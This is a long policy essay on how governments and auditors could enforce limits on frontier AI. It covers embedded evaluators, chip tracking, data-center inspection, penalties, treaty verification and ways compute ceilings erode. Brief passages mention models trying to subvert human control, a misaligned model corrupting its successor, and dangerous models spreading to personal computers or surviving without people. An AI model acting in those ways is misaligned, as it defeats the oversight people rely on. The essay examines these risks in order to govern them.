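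Whistleblowing already happens, and California's SB 53 protects it. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, several colleagues publicly supported him, including Evan Hubinger, a safety lead. But Coxon accused the companies of recklessness rather than of breaking a particular rule, so an inspector could have done little with his statement. Whistleblowers may also reveal trade secrets, which is a reason to give them a government office to report to.

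### Auditors inside the company

In September, Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic permanently, with the same access as its own risk-assessment teams. His November outline for a federal law includes embedded evaluators as one of five principles.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the finished model are testing too late. The Hugging Face attack came much earlier in development, and a misaligned model that only the company was using could corrupt its successor. Auditors of a research cap or a waiting period would also need to work inside the company, because they have to see which models are doing which jobs.

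METR was the first to try this at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks there. They interviewed about 15 employees, examined internal data on compute, headcount and AI use, and took no payment. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. A range that wide would make a legal speed limit very hard to enforce. A cap on research compute should be easier to audit, since counting chip hours doesn't require guessing how fast the company would be without AI.

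Embedded auditors see a company's most valuable secrets, which the company will want to keep out of print. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. It said it was removing information that could speed up other developers, which is a legitimate concern if the goal is to slow the race. METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, but readers must still take much of its judgment on trust. A government regulator could avoid part of this problem by reading the evidence in confidence.

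OpenAI is trying a narrower arrangement. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced pilots with four organizations:

- **Apollo Research** will investigate whether models try to subvert human control. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six staying for four months.
- **METR** will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
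- **Transluce** will spend six weeks reviewing the company's own alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- **Goodfire** will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

None of these projects is a check on how much compute OpenAI uses or how fast it moves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the four are good choices but points out that Altman had promised access like an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than that promise. For example, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

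Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison. METR has few staff, and some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies and share a research center with them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Most importantly, Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

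Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company, but neither this rule nor the voluntary White House Accord gives them any authority. Trump plans a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Auditors would be in a much stronger position if a law gave them a right of entry that the company could not revoke.

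### Following the chips

Sales records can show how much compute a developer has, even if the developer won't cooperate. They identify a chipmaker's customers and give some indication of those customers' plans, but they don't show how customers use the chips. Export licenses already provide some of these records, but there is no international register. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* urges governments to start tracking chips internationally soon, because the task gets harder with every year of delay.

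*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would combine supply-chain data with mandatory reporting, electricity use, public sources and intelligence work to find chips that are already missing from the records. A low compute ceiling requires a nearly perfect count, because even a small share of missing chips could be enough to exceed it. Suppose a maker has sold a million H100s and inspectors can find 960,000. If the missing 40,000 were in one cluster, they could exceed MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 17 hours at 40% utilization. They would need about two years to reach Aguirre's ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP, so a limit that high can tolerate some missing chips.

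### Watching data centers

A cluster of 100,000 H100s can draw about 70 megawatts before cooling, so it is hard to hide. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts and are easy to overlook in an office building. High electricity use suggests that a large data center is running, but inspectors also have to know whether it is training a new model or serving customers.

Inspectors could check compliance with network taps, devices that record the traffic between machines. The AI Futures Project warns that taps could expose users' conversations if inspectors applied them carelessly. Two other methods would reveal less. A protected area on a chip could sign a statement about which program it is running, or a company could provide a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a claim is true without revealing the data behind it.

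Using these methods to enforce AI limits is still only a proposal. Scher and colleagues would begin with inspectors who have constant physical access to the chips, then reduce inspections once tamper-resistant monitoring is built into the hardware. Governments could send inspectors long before such chips are ready, and SB 27 would not require independent verification until October 2028 in any case.

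### How ready governments are to halt AI

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* distinguishes between restrictions on training, post-training (the practice stage and later fine-tuning) and inference. If nobody has trained a dangerous model yet, restricting training may be enough. Once somebody has, governments also need to control who can modify or run it.

The paper lists 35 measures and rates each one's technology as of 2025. It rates 15 high, meaning they face no technological hurdles, and 12 medium because they need significant work. The other eight are rated low because they lack even working prototypes. The table matches some of these measures to the capacity each most directly supports.

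| | High readiness | Medium readiness | Low readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Restrict training** | Compute thresholds; data center inspections | Chips that run models but can't train them efficiently | Chips that enforce rules on their own use |
| **Restrict post-training** | Limits on publishing models' parameters | Protection of parameters from theft | Models that nobody can fine-tune for dangerous abilities |
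| **Restrict inference** | Access for selected users only | Criteria for which data centers to monitor | Models that run only on particular hardware; controls on consumer chips |

A government could use existing technology to inspect large data centers for illegal training runs. Post-training is harder to restrict because it can take much less compute, and anyone with a copy of the parameters can try it. Inference is harder still because companies run models for legitimate customers all day, so inspectors would need to know what the models were doing.

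A measure can rate high and still be unacceptable. Espionage rates high, and so does tracking the movements of key researchers, which many people would consider an abuse in a free country. Some ratings are also out of date. The paper rates auditors inside companies as medium, but METR has since worked inside Anthropic. It rates location tracking in chips as low, but Nvidia has since announced location software.

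In an emergency, authorities can fairly easily shut down a dangerous system running in known data centers, but nobody knows whether they could shut down one that has spread to personal computers. The paper suggests research into drastic measures such as cutting off parts of the electrical grid.

### Checking a rival state

A government can search a domestic company's offices, make its executives testify under oath and protect whistleblowers. It can also choose the auditors itself, whereas the United States and China would have to agree on auditors for any limits they share. The AI Futures Project expects embedded auditors to be enough for domestic limits. It thinks a company is unlikely to tamper physically with its own data centers to defeat monitoring software.

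A state has the means to do that, and may be able to interfere with equipment before it is installed. The group therefore thinks checking another state requires more robust monitoring hardware, which still has to be developed. If an agreement came before the hardware was ready, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips to reassure the other. The group also worries about "dark compute", chips outside the agreement that nobody monitors.

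Under the MIRI draft treaty, the United States and China would each gather their own evidence and share information. They could also use challenge inspections, in which one country demands to see a suspicious site in another. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows these inspections but lets the host cover equipment or restrict access to protect unrelated secrets. No member demanded a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so a right to inspect may be of little use if governments are afraid to exercise it.

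Inspections are important because other evidence can produce false alarms. Suppose that 2% of data centers are breaking the rules, and that remote monitoring flags 80% of those and 5% of the honest ones. Then

chance that a flagged site is cheating = (0.02 × 0.8) / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 25%

Three out of four alarms would be false, so a country that retaliated after every alarm would soon wreck the agreement. If it could send inspectors instead, it would usually find an innocent explanation.

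Military data centers are one of the hardest cases. A government might use the same chips to analyze intelligence or plan operations, and wouldn't want a rival inspecting them. But if a treaty exempted military sites, one site with 10,000 H100s could exceed MIRI's ceiling in about three days. Inspectors might agree to count the chips and limit the connections between them without seeing the programs, but they would then be less certain what the chips were doing.

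Classified research is even harder to check. A few scientists can develop a better training method with little equipment, and a scientist who reports a classified project may go to prison. Scher and colleagues cite experience with restricting research on nuclear and chemical weapons. But AI research is harder to recognize from outside because it needs no unusual materials and much of it looks like ordinary programming.

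*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests a moratorium on making new AI chips, which would avoid some of these problems. There are only dozens of highly advanced chip factories, and rivals could use satellite images and electricity monitoring to check that the factories had shut down, without having to enter a military data center. But developers could still use all the chips they already had.

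No state currently has a right to inspect another's AI projects. The closest arrangement is the planned US–China hotline, which relies on each country to report its own incidents.

### Making a breach unprofitable

A penalty deters a company if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from the breach

Suppose an illegal training run would raise a company's chance of winning a $200 billion market from 30% to 40%. The breach is then worth $20 billion to the company. If the chance of detection is 25%, only a fine above $80 billion would deter the company.

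That assumes the company keeps its gain after paying the fine. If inspectors can detect the run early and a court orders the company to stop, the company gains only when it escapes detection. The necessary fine then falls to

gain × (1 − chance of detection) / chance of detection

| Chance of detection | Fine needed if the company keeps its gain | Fine needed if a court stops the run in time |
|---|---|---|
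| 10% | $200 billion | $180 billion |
| 25% | $80 billion | $60 billion |
| 50% | $40 billion | $20 billion |
| 90% | $22 billion | $2.2 billion |

The AI Kill Switch Act's maximum penalty for a year of disobedience is $7.3 billion. In this example, that fine would be enough only if detection were very likely and early. Lawmakers who want a limit to hold should therefore put at least as much effort into inspectors and fast court orders as into the size of the fine.

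Criminal liability can deter the people in charge even if the company could easily pay a fine. An executive who owns 1% of the company might gain $200 million from the breach, but would serve any prison sentence personally. The Sanders–Casar bill's maximum sentence of 20 years would be a powerful deterrent if prosecutors could prove who knew about the breach. But the threat of prison may also keep employees who took part from reporting it. US competition law offers a possible remedy, since the first member of a cartel to confess can often escape prosecution.

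A government could also punish a breach by cutting off the company's supply of chips. If rivals triple their compute in a year and the company can buy no chips, it ends the year with a third as much compute as a rival that started level with it. This makes the company less likely to win the race it cheated to win. The penalty works best against companies that need new chips soon, and poorly against one about to finish its decisive training run.

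### Punishing a state

No court can imprison a government, so the threat has to come from other states. Sometimes it is enough for them to resume the race. In the prisoner's dilemma with two countries, a secret breach is worth 0.8 and compliance 0.675. If the other country discovers the breach and rushes too, the cheat gets 0.5. With a probability *p* of detection, cheating doesn't pay if

0.5*p* + 0.8(1 − *p*) < 0.675, so *p* > 42%

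Threatening to resume the race works only if a country discovers the other's cheating early enough to catch up.

Economic sanctions and a chip embargo could further punish smaller countries that break the rules. They are less promising against the United States or China, which are too important to isolate easily and would each have a veto on the MIRI treaty's executive council. If one of the two broke the treaty, the other would probably have to respond outside the council.

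The most dangerous response to a breach is force. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) examines a world in which states threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects, which Dan Hendrycks and co-authors call "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". The threat might slow development without a treaty, and states might never have to carry it out. But it works only if each state can see what its rivals are building and can damage it.

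Under this arrangement, AI projects must be secure enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model, yet exposed enough for a rival state to watch and sabotage them. Companies are now trying to protect their models from state hackers, which could reduce that exposure. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war in this scenario as high. They would rather use the arrangement as a step toward an agreement with proper inspections, because a state that misjudged a rival's progress might attack a project that posed no immediate threat.

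## How limits lose force over time

A limit can stop working even if inspectors catch every breach. Developers barred from their first choice will turn to the next best option, which may improve once more people work on it.

Suppose a developer can make 10 units of progress a year by training larger models, or 7 by spending the same money on better methods. If larger models are banned, the developer switches to better methods and loses only 3 units a year. If the extra work on methods then raises their yield to 9 units a year, the loss falls to 1.

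### Battleships and missile launchers

One example from arms control is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which five powers agreed to limit their battleships, battlecruisers and aircraft carriers. They could still build any number of cruisers displacing up to 10,000 tons each, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty*.

Admirals soon wanted cruisers built to the treaty's limits of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, and in 1925 the US Navy's chief of operations recommended building them. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed after the Americans and British clashed over the size, guns and number of cruisers. The United States, Britain and Japan did not limit cruisers, destroyers and submarines as well until the London Naval Treaty of 1930.

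The loophole did less damage than this might suggest. A U.S. Naval Institute history of the treaties recounts that the powers scrapped battleships as promised and cut their naval budgets. Congress authorized eight of the large cruisers but at first paid for only two. A 10,000-ton cruiser was also a poor substitute for a 35,000-ton battleship. Japan walked out of the talks in 1936 because the United States and Britain would not accept a Japanese fleet as large as their own.

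In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of their missile launchers in the SALT I agreement. The United States could keep 1,054 silos for land-based missiles and the Soviet Union 1,618. But the agreement didn't limit warheads, as the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* explains, so both countries could put several on each missile and aim them at different targets. With three warheads per missile, 1,054 silos could hold 3,162 warheads.

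SALT I did not cause this shift, though. The United States had added no strategic missiles since 1967 and was already fitting its existing missiles with multiple warheads during the talks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *SALT 1*. The agreement froze the number of missiles, which the United States had already stopped increasing, but did not limit the number of warheads, which was about to grow. Two years later, the two countries agreed on a framework that would limit each side to 1,320 launchers with multiple warheads (Atomic Archive, *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*).

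A limit on the size of training runs could repeat this mistake if most AI progress already comes from other sources. Naval negotiators had eight years to close their loophole, but a limit on AI training might not last that long.

### How long a training ceiling lasts

Better methods and data reduce the compute needed for a given capability, which researchers call algorithmic progress. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *a* each year, then

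years until a model fits under the ceiling = ln(compute needed today / ceiling) / ln(*a*)

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of *a* from 3 to 60. The table shows how long different compute ceilings would block a dangerous model that needs 10²⁷ FLOP today.

| Ceiling | 3× a year | 10× a year | 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 4.2 years | 2 years | 1.1 years |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 6.3 years | 3 years | 1.7 years |
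| 10²² FLOP | 10.5 years | 5 years | 2.8 years |

A government could lower the ceiling as methods improve. But if they improve 10× a year, the ceiling would have to fall from 10²⁵ FLOP to 10²² within three years. A single H100 can do about that much computation in nine or ten months at 40% utilization. Inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller clusters, and the ceiling would rule out more and more harmless models. *Is a pause enforceable?* suggests that every policy may have a breakdown point, a size below which governments can no longer police training runs. Barnett thinks compute-based limits would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

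### Why the estimates differ so much

The figure of 3× a year comes from Ho and colleagues, who in 2024 compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their finding that the pretraining compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. That is about 2.7× a year, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.8× to 6.3×.

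The 60× figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), in which Scher looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and included the practice stage of training. For each of several scores on an index of AI tests, he found the models that reached the score with less compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through them to estimate how fast the required compute fell. The median rate was 16× a year. When he weighted the lines by his own judgment, the average was nearly 60×.

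Scher's lines range from about 2× to 30,000× a year, and a commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* argued that this spread made the method unreliable. The commenter also suspected that two inefficiently trained models had driven the result. Scher ran the analysis again without them and got 44× instead of 60×, with the same median. He expected about 20× over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×, and never treated 60× as his best guess.

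Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. It describes the evidence as "pretty shoddy", partly because companies rarely publish how much compute they use.

The higher estimates measure how quickly developers catch up with a capability that somebody has already reached. Those developers can study the leading model, copy the methods used to build it and train on its outputs. If everyone obeyed a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP, there would be no 10²⁷ FLOP model to copy, so a lower rate is probably a better guide to how long the ceiling would last. The higher rates matter more if a dangerous model already exists, or if a country outside the agreement trains one.

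A ceiling might also slow algorithmic progress, because some methods help mainly with large models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares Transformers, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. Epoch AI reports that a Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The paper attributes close to 90% of the efficiency gains by 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to methods whose benefits grow with compute. It concludes that small models have improved far more slowly than researchers had assumed. But its experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the conclusion depends on extrapolating over several orders of magnitude.

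*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which capability grows in proportion to the quality of the methods, *A*, until *A* equals the amount of training compute, *T*. Capability then stays at *T*² however much the methods improve, so a cap on training compute would limit it indefinitely. According to the paper, this is unlikely in practice because researchers facing a lasting compute limit might develop methods better suited to small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

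### How much compute does a new method need?

Researchers need compute to test new methods, so a strict enough cap might keep them from finding any. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining methods used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He went back to each method's original paper and, where it gave enough detail, added up the FLOP used in all its experiments. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips. The Transformer, for example, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips.

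Barnett then asked how many of these methods researchers could have developed under various caps. A cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a limit of eight H100s. He concluded that caps alone are "unlikely to dramatically slow AI algorithmic progress".

Nine of the 36 methods took almost no FLOP to develop, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, which researchers could test without training whole models. Some still required a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a method for dividing a model's training among many chips, took negligible FLOP but needed a cluster about as fast as 50 H100s. A limit on chips could therefore stop some research that a limit on FLOP would allow.

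Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and most later tests on larger models, so the researchers used more compute than he counted. But they had little reason to save compute, and some could probably have used less. He also had no data on methods that companies keep secret, and he didn't study the practice stage of training.

Barnett's study shows which methods researchers could have found under a cap, but not how long it would have taken to find them. A company that loses 90% of its compute may still be able to run any one of its experiments, but not ten at once. The study's result is therefore compatible with the roughly sixfold slowdown that the AI Futures Model predicts for such a company.

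Caps could also become more effective over time. Among methods that took a measurable number of FLOP, the compute used to develop a new one grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the median for new methods would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, which is the ceiling MIRI proposes for a whole training run.

Barnett also applies his finding to chip controls. He thinks rival states already have enough hardware to keep improving their methods, which conflicts with Anthropic's argument that a country short of compute will fall behind because it can run fewer experiments. His data support the claim that such countries can find new methods, but can't show how quickly. He recommends combining compute caps with other measures, such as legal limits. MIRI's draft treaty does this by restricting some research directly.

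### More thinking at inference

Developers can get better answers from a model without further training by letting it reason for longer, having it try a problem many times and picking the best attempt, or giving it tools and a memory. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that these methods might let a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP match the performance that would otherwise require 10²⁶. This weakens training ceilings and every legal threshold based on training compute. Ansari finds that the EU's AI Act, the rescinded US executive order and Britain's emerging rules all set thresholds without tying any obligation to inference compute.

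Using more inference to make up for less training can be expensive. By one estimate, developers can cut inference compute tenfold by using 10 to 100 times as much for training. If the same ratio holds in reverse, a model with a hundredth of the training compute would need 10 to 100 times as much inference for each answer. A company might be unable to afford this for millions of customers but could still pay for a few hundred answers that helped it build a better model. A limit on training compute could therefore keep a capability out of commercial products while developers still used it internally.

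One response is to count inference compute too. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including it in any measure of a model's performance, and Aguirre's proposed speed limit would restrict it directly. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) wants regulators to monitor data, inference compute and new methods as well as the size of training runs. Barnett is not very worried about this problem as long as dangerous results take a lot of inference, because developers might then need large clusters that inspectors already watch.

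Regulators could also make cloud companies identify their customers and keep records of how those customers use models. This is harder for inference than for training, because a cloud company may have a few customers with large training runs but receives enormous numbers of small requests from other people's programs. Reading those requests would also invade users' privacy far more than checking the size of a training run.

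Ansari rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or control inference and finds that 15 rely on technology that major companies already use. None is adequate against a highly capable state running the models itself. These measures could therefore support a domestic law much sooner than a treaty between the United States and China.

### Training across many sites

Large training runs are easy to find partly because they have taken place in large data centers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes two ways this is changing. Companies have already trained several frontier models across more than one of their own data centers. Startups are also working on ways to train models over the internet, without central control, on computers owned by many different people. These startups had raised about $145 million by mid-2025.

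If a company trains a model across several registered data centers, inspectors can add up the compute, provided the rules apply to the whole run and not to each site. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares splitting a run between cloud providers to splitting bank deposits so that each stays below the reporting limit. Training over the internet is a greater threat to compute limits that rely on finding large clusters, and smuggled chips add to the threat because inspectors may not know they exist.

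The danger depends on how high the limit is set. Under MIRI's draft treaty, people could keep clusters of up to 16 H100s without monitoring. At 40% utilization, it would take about 5,000 such clusters, worth around $2.5 billion, to perform 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, even if connecting them over the internet didn't slow them down. But if the compute needed for a dangerous model fell tenfold a year, about five clusters would be enough after three years.

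Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* finds that training over the internet is growing about 20-fold a year and that frontier-sized runs are technically feasible. Epoch AI still thinks decentralized developers are unlikely to gather a frontier amount of compute this decade. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance, is more skeptical of controls. He sees AI compute as "just distributed computing" and thinks governing it would take total control of the world's computing infrastructure, which he considers unrealistic at best.

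Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, since large models need a lot of it, or lowering the cluster size at which monitoring begins. Internet providers could look for suspicious traffic, though a skilled group might hide it, and intelligence agencies could search for illegal projects. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) also concludes that regulators must plan for this kind of evasion when writing the rules.

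### Distillation and open weights

In distillation, a smaller model learns from a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with only 3% of its training compute. Distillation weakens training ceilings, and it weakens chip controls because foreign companies can learn from models they couldn't have trained. It also makes exemptions for smaller models more dangerous. SB 27, a bill introduced in California in December 2026, has such an exemption for models under 10²⁵ FLOP.

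Developers can make distillation harder by restricting access to their best models, and regulators could count the teacher's training compute toward the student's total, as Aguirre's rule would. A ceiling that everyone obeys also provides some protection, since a student can't copy a teacher that nobody has trained. That protection is incomplete because a developer can let a model think for a long time, train a new model to give the same answers quickly, and repeat the process. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* warns that this could speed up AI progress while giving policymakers less insight into the most advanced models.

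Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model. This weakens nearly every limit on use, including permits, recalls, waiting periods and shutdown orders, because the developer no longer controls the copies. The weights of the largest open models total about one terabyte and download in a little over two hours on a gigabit connection. Users can also remove the model's built-in safeguards with further training.

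Governments could respond by stopping developers from publishing dangerous models. They could also try to contain a model that only a few people had received, but Barnett notes that they would struggle to prove that nobody had made further copies. Ansari cites Gomes, who argues that restricting open models without also controlling hardware only moves the risk elsewhere.

### Moving to another country

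Researchers who can't do their work legally in one country may move to another. This weakens limits on research in particular, since knowledge of a method is much easier to take across a border than a data center is. Barnett discusses tracking AI researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work, but this would fail if they moved to states that refused to cooperate.

As long as few people can advance the frontier, colleagues and intelligence agencies might notice if many of them disappeared into a secret project. The best protection is an agreement with so many member countries that researchers have few attractive places to go outside it. This is one reason MIRI wants the United States and China to press other countries to join.

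### A pause with a clock

A pause can become harder to maintain even if all countries obey it and nobody finds a better method. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind that both stop making their AI more capable. Each fears that the other will secretly resume and needs enough time to respond if it does.

Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause. A country that secretly resumes development therefore makes faster progress the longer the pause has lasted. At the start, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader's frozen models. After two years, it would need only 5.7. The leader has to detect cheating sooner, so monitoring costs more, and eventually it costs more than the agreement is worth. In Gan's example, that happens after 18.9 months. The time changes under other assumptions:

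- **Both countries do verified safety research:** 25.5 months
- **Monitoring costs half as much:** 31.8 months
- **Monitoring costs twice as much:** the agreement isn't worth making at all

An agreement is harder to keep when the follower has as much compute as the leader. A follower six months behind would then catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

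The dates depend on Gan's assumptions about what each country values and how quickly the follower learns, so they are not forecasts. But the mechanism is plausible, and it is a problem for the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China pause for five years. In Gan's model, a freeze on new AI chips would stop the mechanism, because compute would no longer grow.

### What governments could not undo

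Barnett lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and judges how hard each would be to reverse.

| | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hardware** | None | Governments lose track of existing chips or of new production | Developers defeat the monitoring of chips |
| **Training thresholds** | Methods keep improving; new approaches or longer inference replace large training runs | Training spreads across many sites; limits on research fail | None |
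| **Dangerous models** | Somebody trains one, releases one, or releases one that can survive without people | None | None |
| **Politics** | None | Society comes to depend on AI; power shifts among countries | Companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; threats of punishment lack force |

The irreversible losses all involve knowledge or software. A government can reverse a decision about inspections, but it can't recall every copy of a model or make researchers forget a method. These are Barnett's judgments, and he works at MIRI, which wants to halt frontier development. Still, most people who doubt the danger could agree with him about what is hard to undo.

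Barnett argues that preventing the training of a dangerous model is much easier than containing it afterwards. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so to contain it, inspectors would have to monitor even small clusters and find out what people were doing with them. Developers also make many copies of a model during training, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival state that all of them have been deleted.

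Nobody knows where the points of no return are. A developer may discover that its model is dangerous only after training it, and a government may not notice when too many chips have gone missing. Barnett therefore wants governments to act before they are sure they need a limit, using measures that would not stop anyone from training a model today. Governments could require new chips to report their location, steer small buyers toward renting chips in large data centers, and keep chipmaking equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspections.

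Governments may already have lost part of the easier option. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help develop a directly harmful one, and Claude may meet that definition because it already writes most of Anthropic's code.

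## What limits cost and whom they favour

Barnett wants governments to act early because they can't reverse some losses. Opponents of limits point out that acting early can also do harm. A country that slows down may lose its lead, and people who are ill now may die waiting for treatments AI would have found. Limits also give power to whoever enforces them, and could make progress more sudden once they end.

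### Losing the lead to China

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because an authoritarian state could then build powerful AI first. He also thinks the benefits are great and developers can build AI safely. If Anthropic came to believe otherwise, he writes, it would stop. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* adds that the countries that lead in AI can shape the rules for it. Carlsmith favors restraint but worries that AI could give an authoritarian state permanent military and economic dominance. He thinks people who work on AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this trade-off.

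The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by about four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because China would have less to copy.

Suppose the lead is six months. If China needs 12 months to cover it while the United States stands still, China is moving at half its usual speed. Suppose also that China's speed rises steadily with America's, back to full speed when the United States is at full speed. If the United States moves at a fraction *u* of full speed, China closes the gap at a rate of ½(1 − *u*), so

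months until China catches up = 12 / (1 − *u*)

American companies could halt completely for 12 months before losing their lead. At half speed, they would keep the lead for 24 months and make 12 months of progress in that time. Either way, the United States gains a year. Slowing down is probably the better use of that year, because safety researchers would have capable models for more of it.

The AI Futures Project argues that the United States could speed up AI development again if Chinese dominance became imminent. That assumes American officials would know how far China had come. The group also points out that American companies can't yet keep state hackers out, so China might steal the most capable models soon after they are finished. If companies slowed down while improving their security, the American lead could be larger by the time it mattered most.

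Amodei hopes to gain roughly a year, but Lifland wants many more, which he thinks would probably take an international agreement. He and his colleagues would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, then try hard to negotiate. If China was determined to race anyway, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they had to. Neither Lifland nor Amodei wants China to win. They disagree mostly about how long it will take to make superintelligence safe, and nobody has good evidence on that.

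An agreement could also cause the leading country to lose its lead. Carlsmith asks how an international body would decide that a country may safely take the next step. The body would have to study the country's methods, and some of its staff might secretly work for a rival. Within one country, a regulator can keep each company's secrets from the others, but there is no obvious neutral party between the United States and China. Any methods that leaked would also help secret projects. An agreement that simply stopped everyone from advancing would avoid this problem, but it would have no way to approve safe models.

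Losing the lead may also matter less than Amodei thinks. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination, when manufacturing, energy and alliances count too. If AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh all of those, he sees no reason to assume the United States would still control it.

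### When a lifted limit leads to a jump

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, which dates from the time of GPT-4, uses "overhang" for a situation in which developers could quickly make their models more capable if they were allowed to. Critics of training ceilings fear that years of delayed progress would then arrive all at once. According to the essay, a ceiling leads to such a jump only if it ends suddenly or a developer finds a way around it, and only if developers can catch up with where they would have been without it.

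A ceiling could end suddenly if the law expired, a court struck it down, or the government repealed it after an alarming advance abroad.

It is less clear whether developers could catch up once a ceiling ended. They might jump straight to the model size they would otherwise have reached, or resume at the old rate from where they stopped. AI Impacts expects something in between. A developer would do better at a 10²⁸ FLOP training run if it had already learned from one of 10²⁷. More capable models also speed up research and bring in money and staff, so developers would come out of a ceiling with less research done, less money and fewer staff than they would otherwise have had.

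Suppose a ceiling lasts two years while the compute available for the largest runs keeps growing fivefold a year. If the government then removed the ceiling all at once, the next run could be 25 times as large as the last. If it instead raised the ceiling tenfold a year, the ceiling would take more than four years to catch up with the available compute. AI Impacts recommends planning for the end of a ceiling, perhaps by raising it gradually or replacing it with safety audits. A limit on making chips causes less overhang because the spare chips are not made.

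### Mutually assured compute destruction

Overhang is a much bigger problem for a long international pause. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) sets out Plan A, the course the AI Futures Project recommends. Under this plan, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. Developers must publish all their AI research, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier.

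The deal holds back better methods but lets compute keep growing, because larger models with readable reasoning are probably safer than small, ingenious ones. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that all this compute would make a breakdown of the deal far more dangerous. It cites the AI Futures Project's own estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. So

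speed-up = 5^log₁₀(growth in compute)

Under Plan A, compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. This would speed up an intelligence explosion 25-fold in 2033 and 625-fold in 2040, so one that would have lasted a year would take two weeks in 2033 and about 14 hours in 2040. A party that cheated could also immediately use all the published methods that the deal had banned.

People who think AI is 99% likely to cause extinction without a deal have little to lose if a deal's collapse leads to a faster intelligence explosion. But if the risk was only 10%, and a shortage of compute would have prevented any explosion, a deal that collapses could be much worse than no deal.

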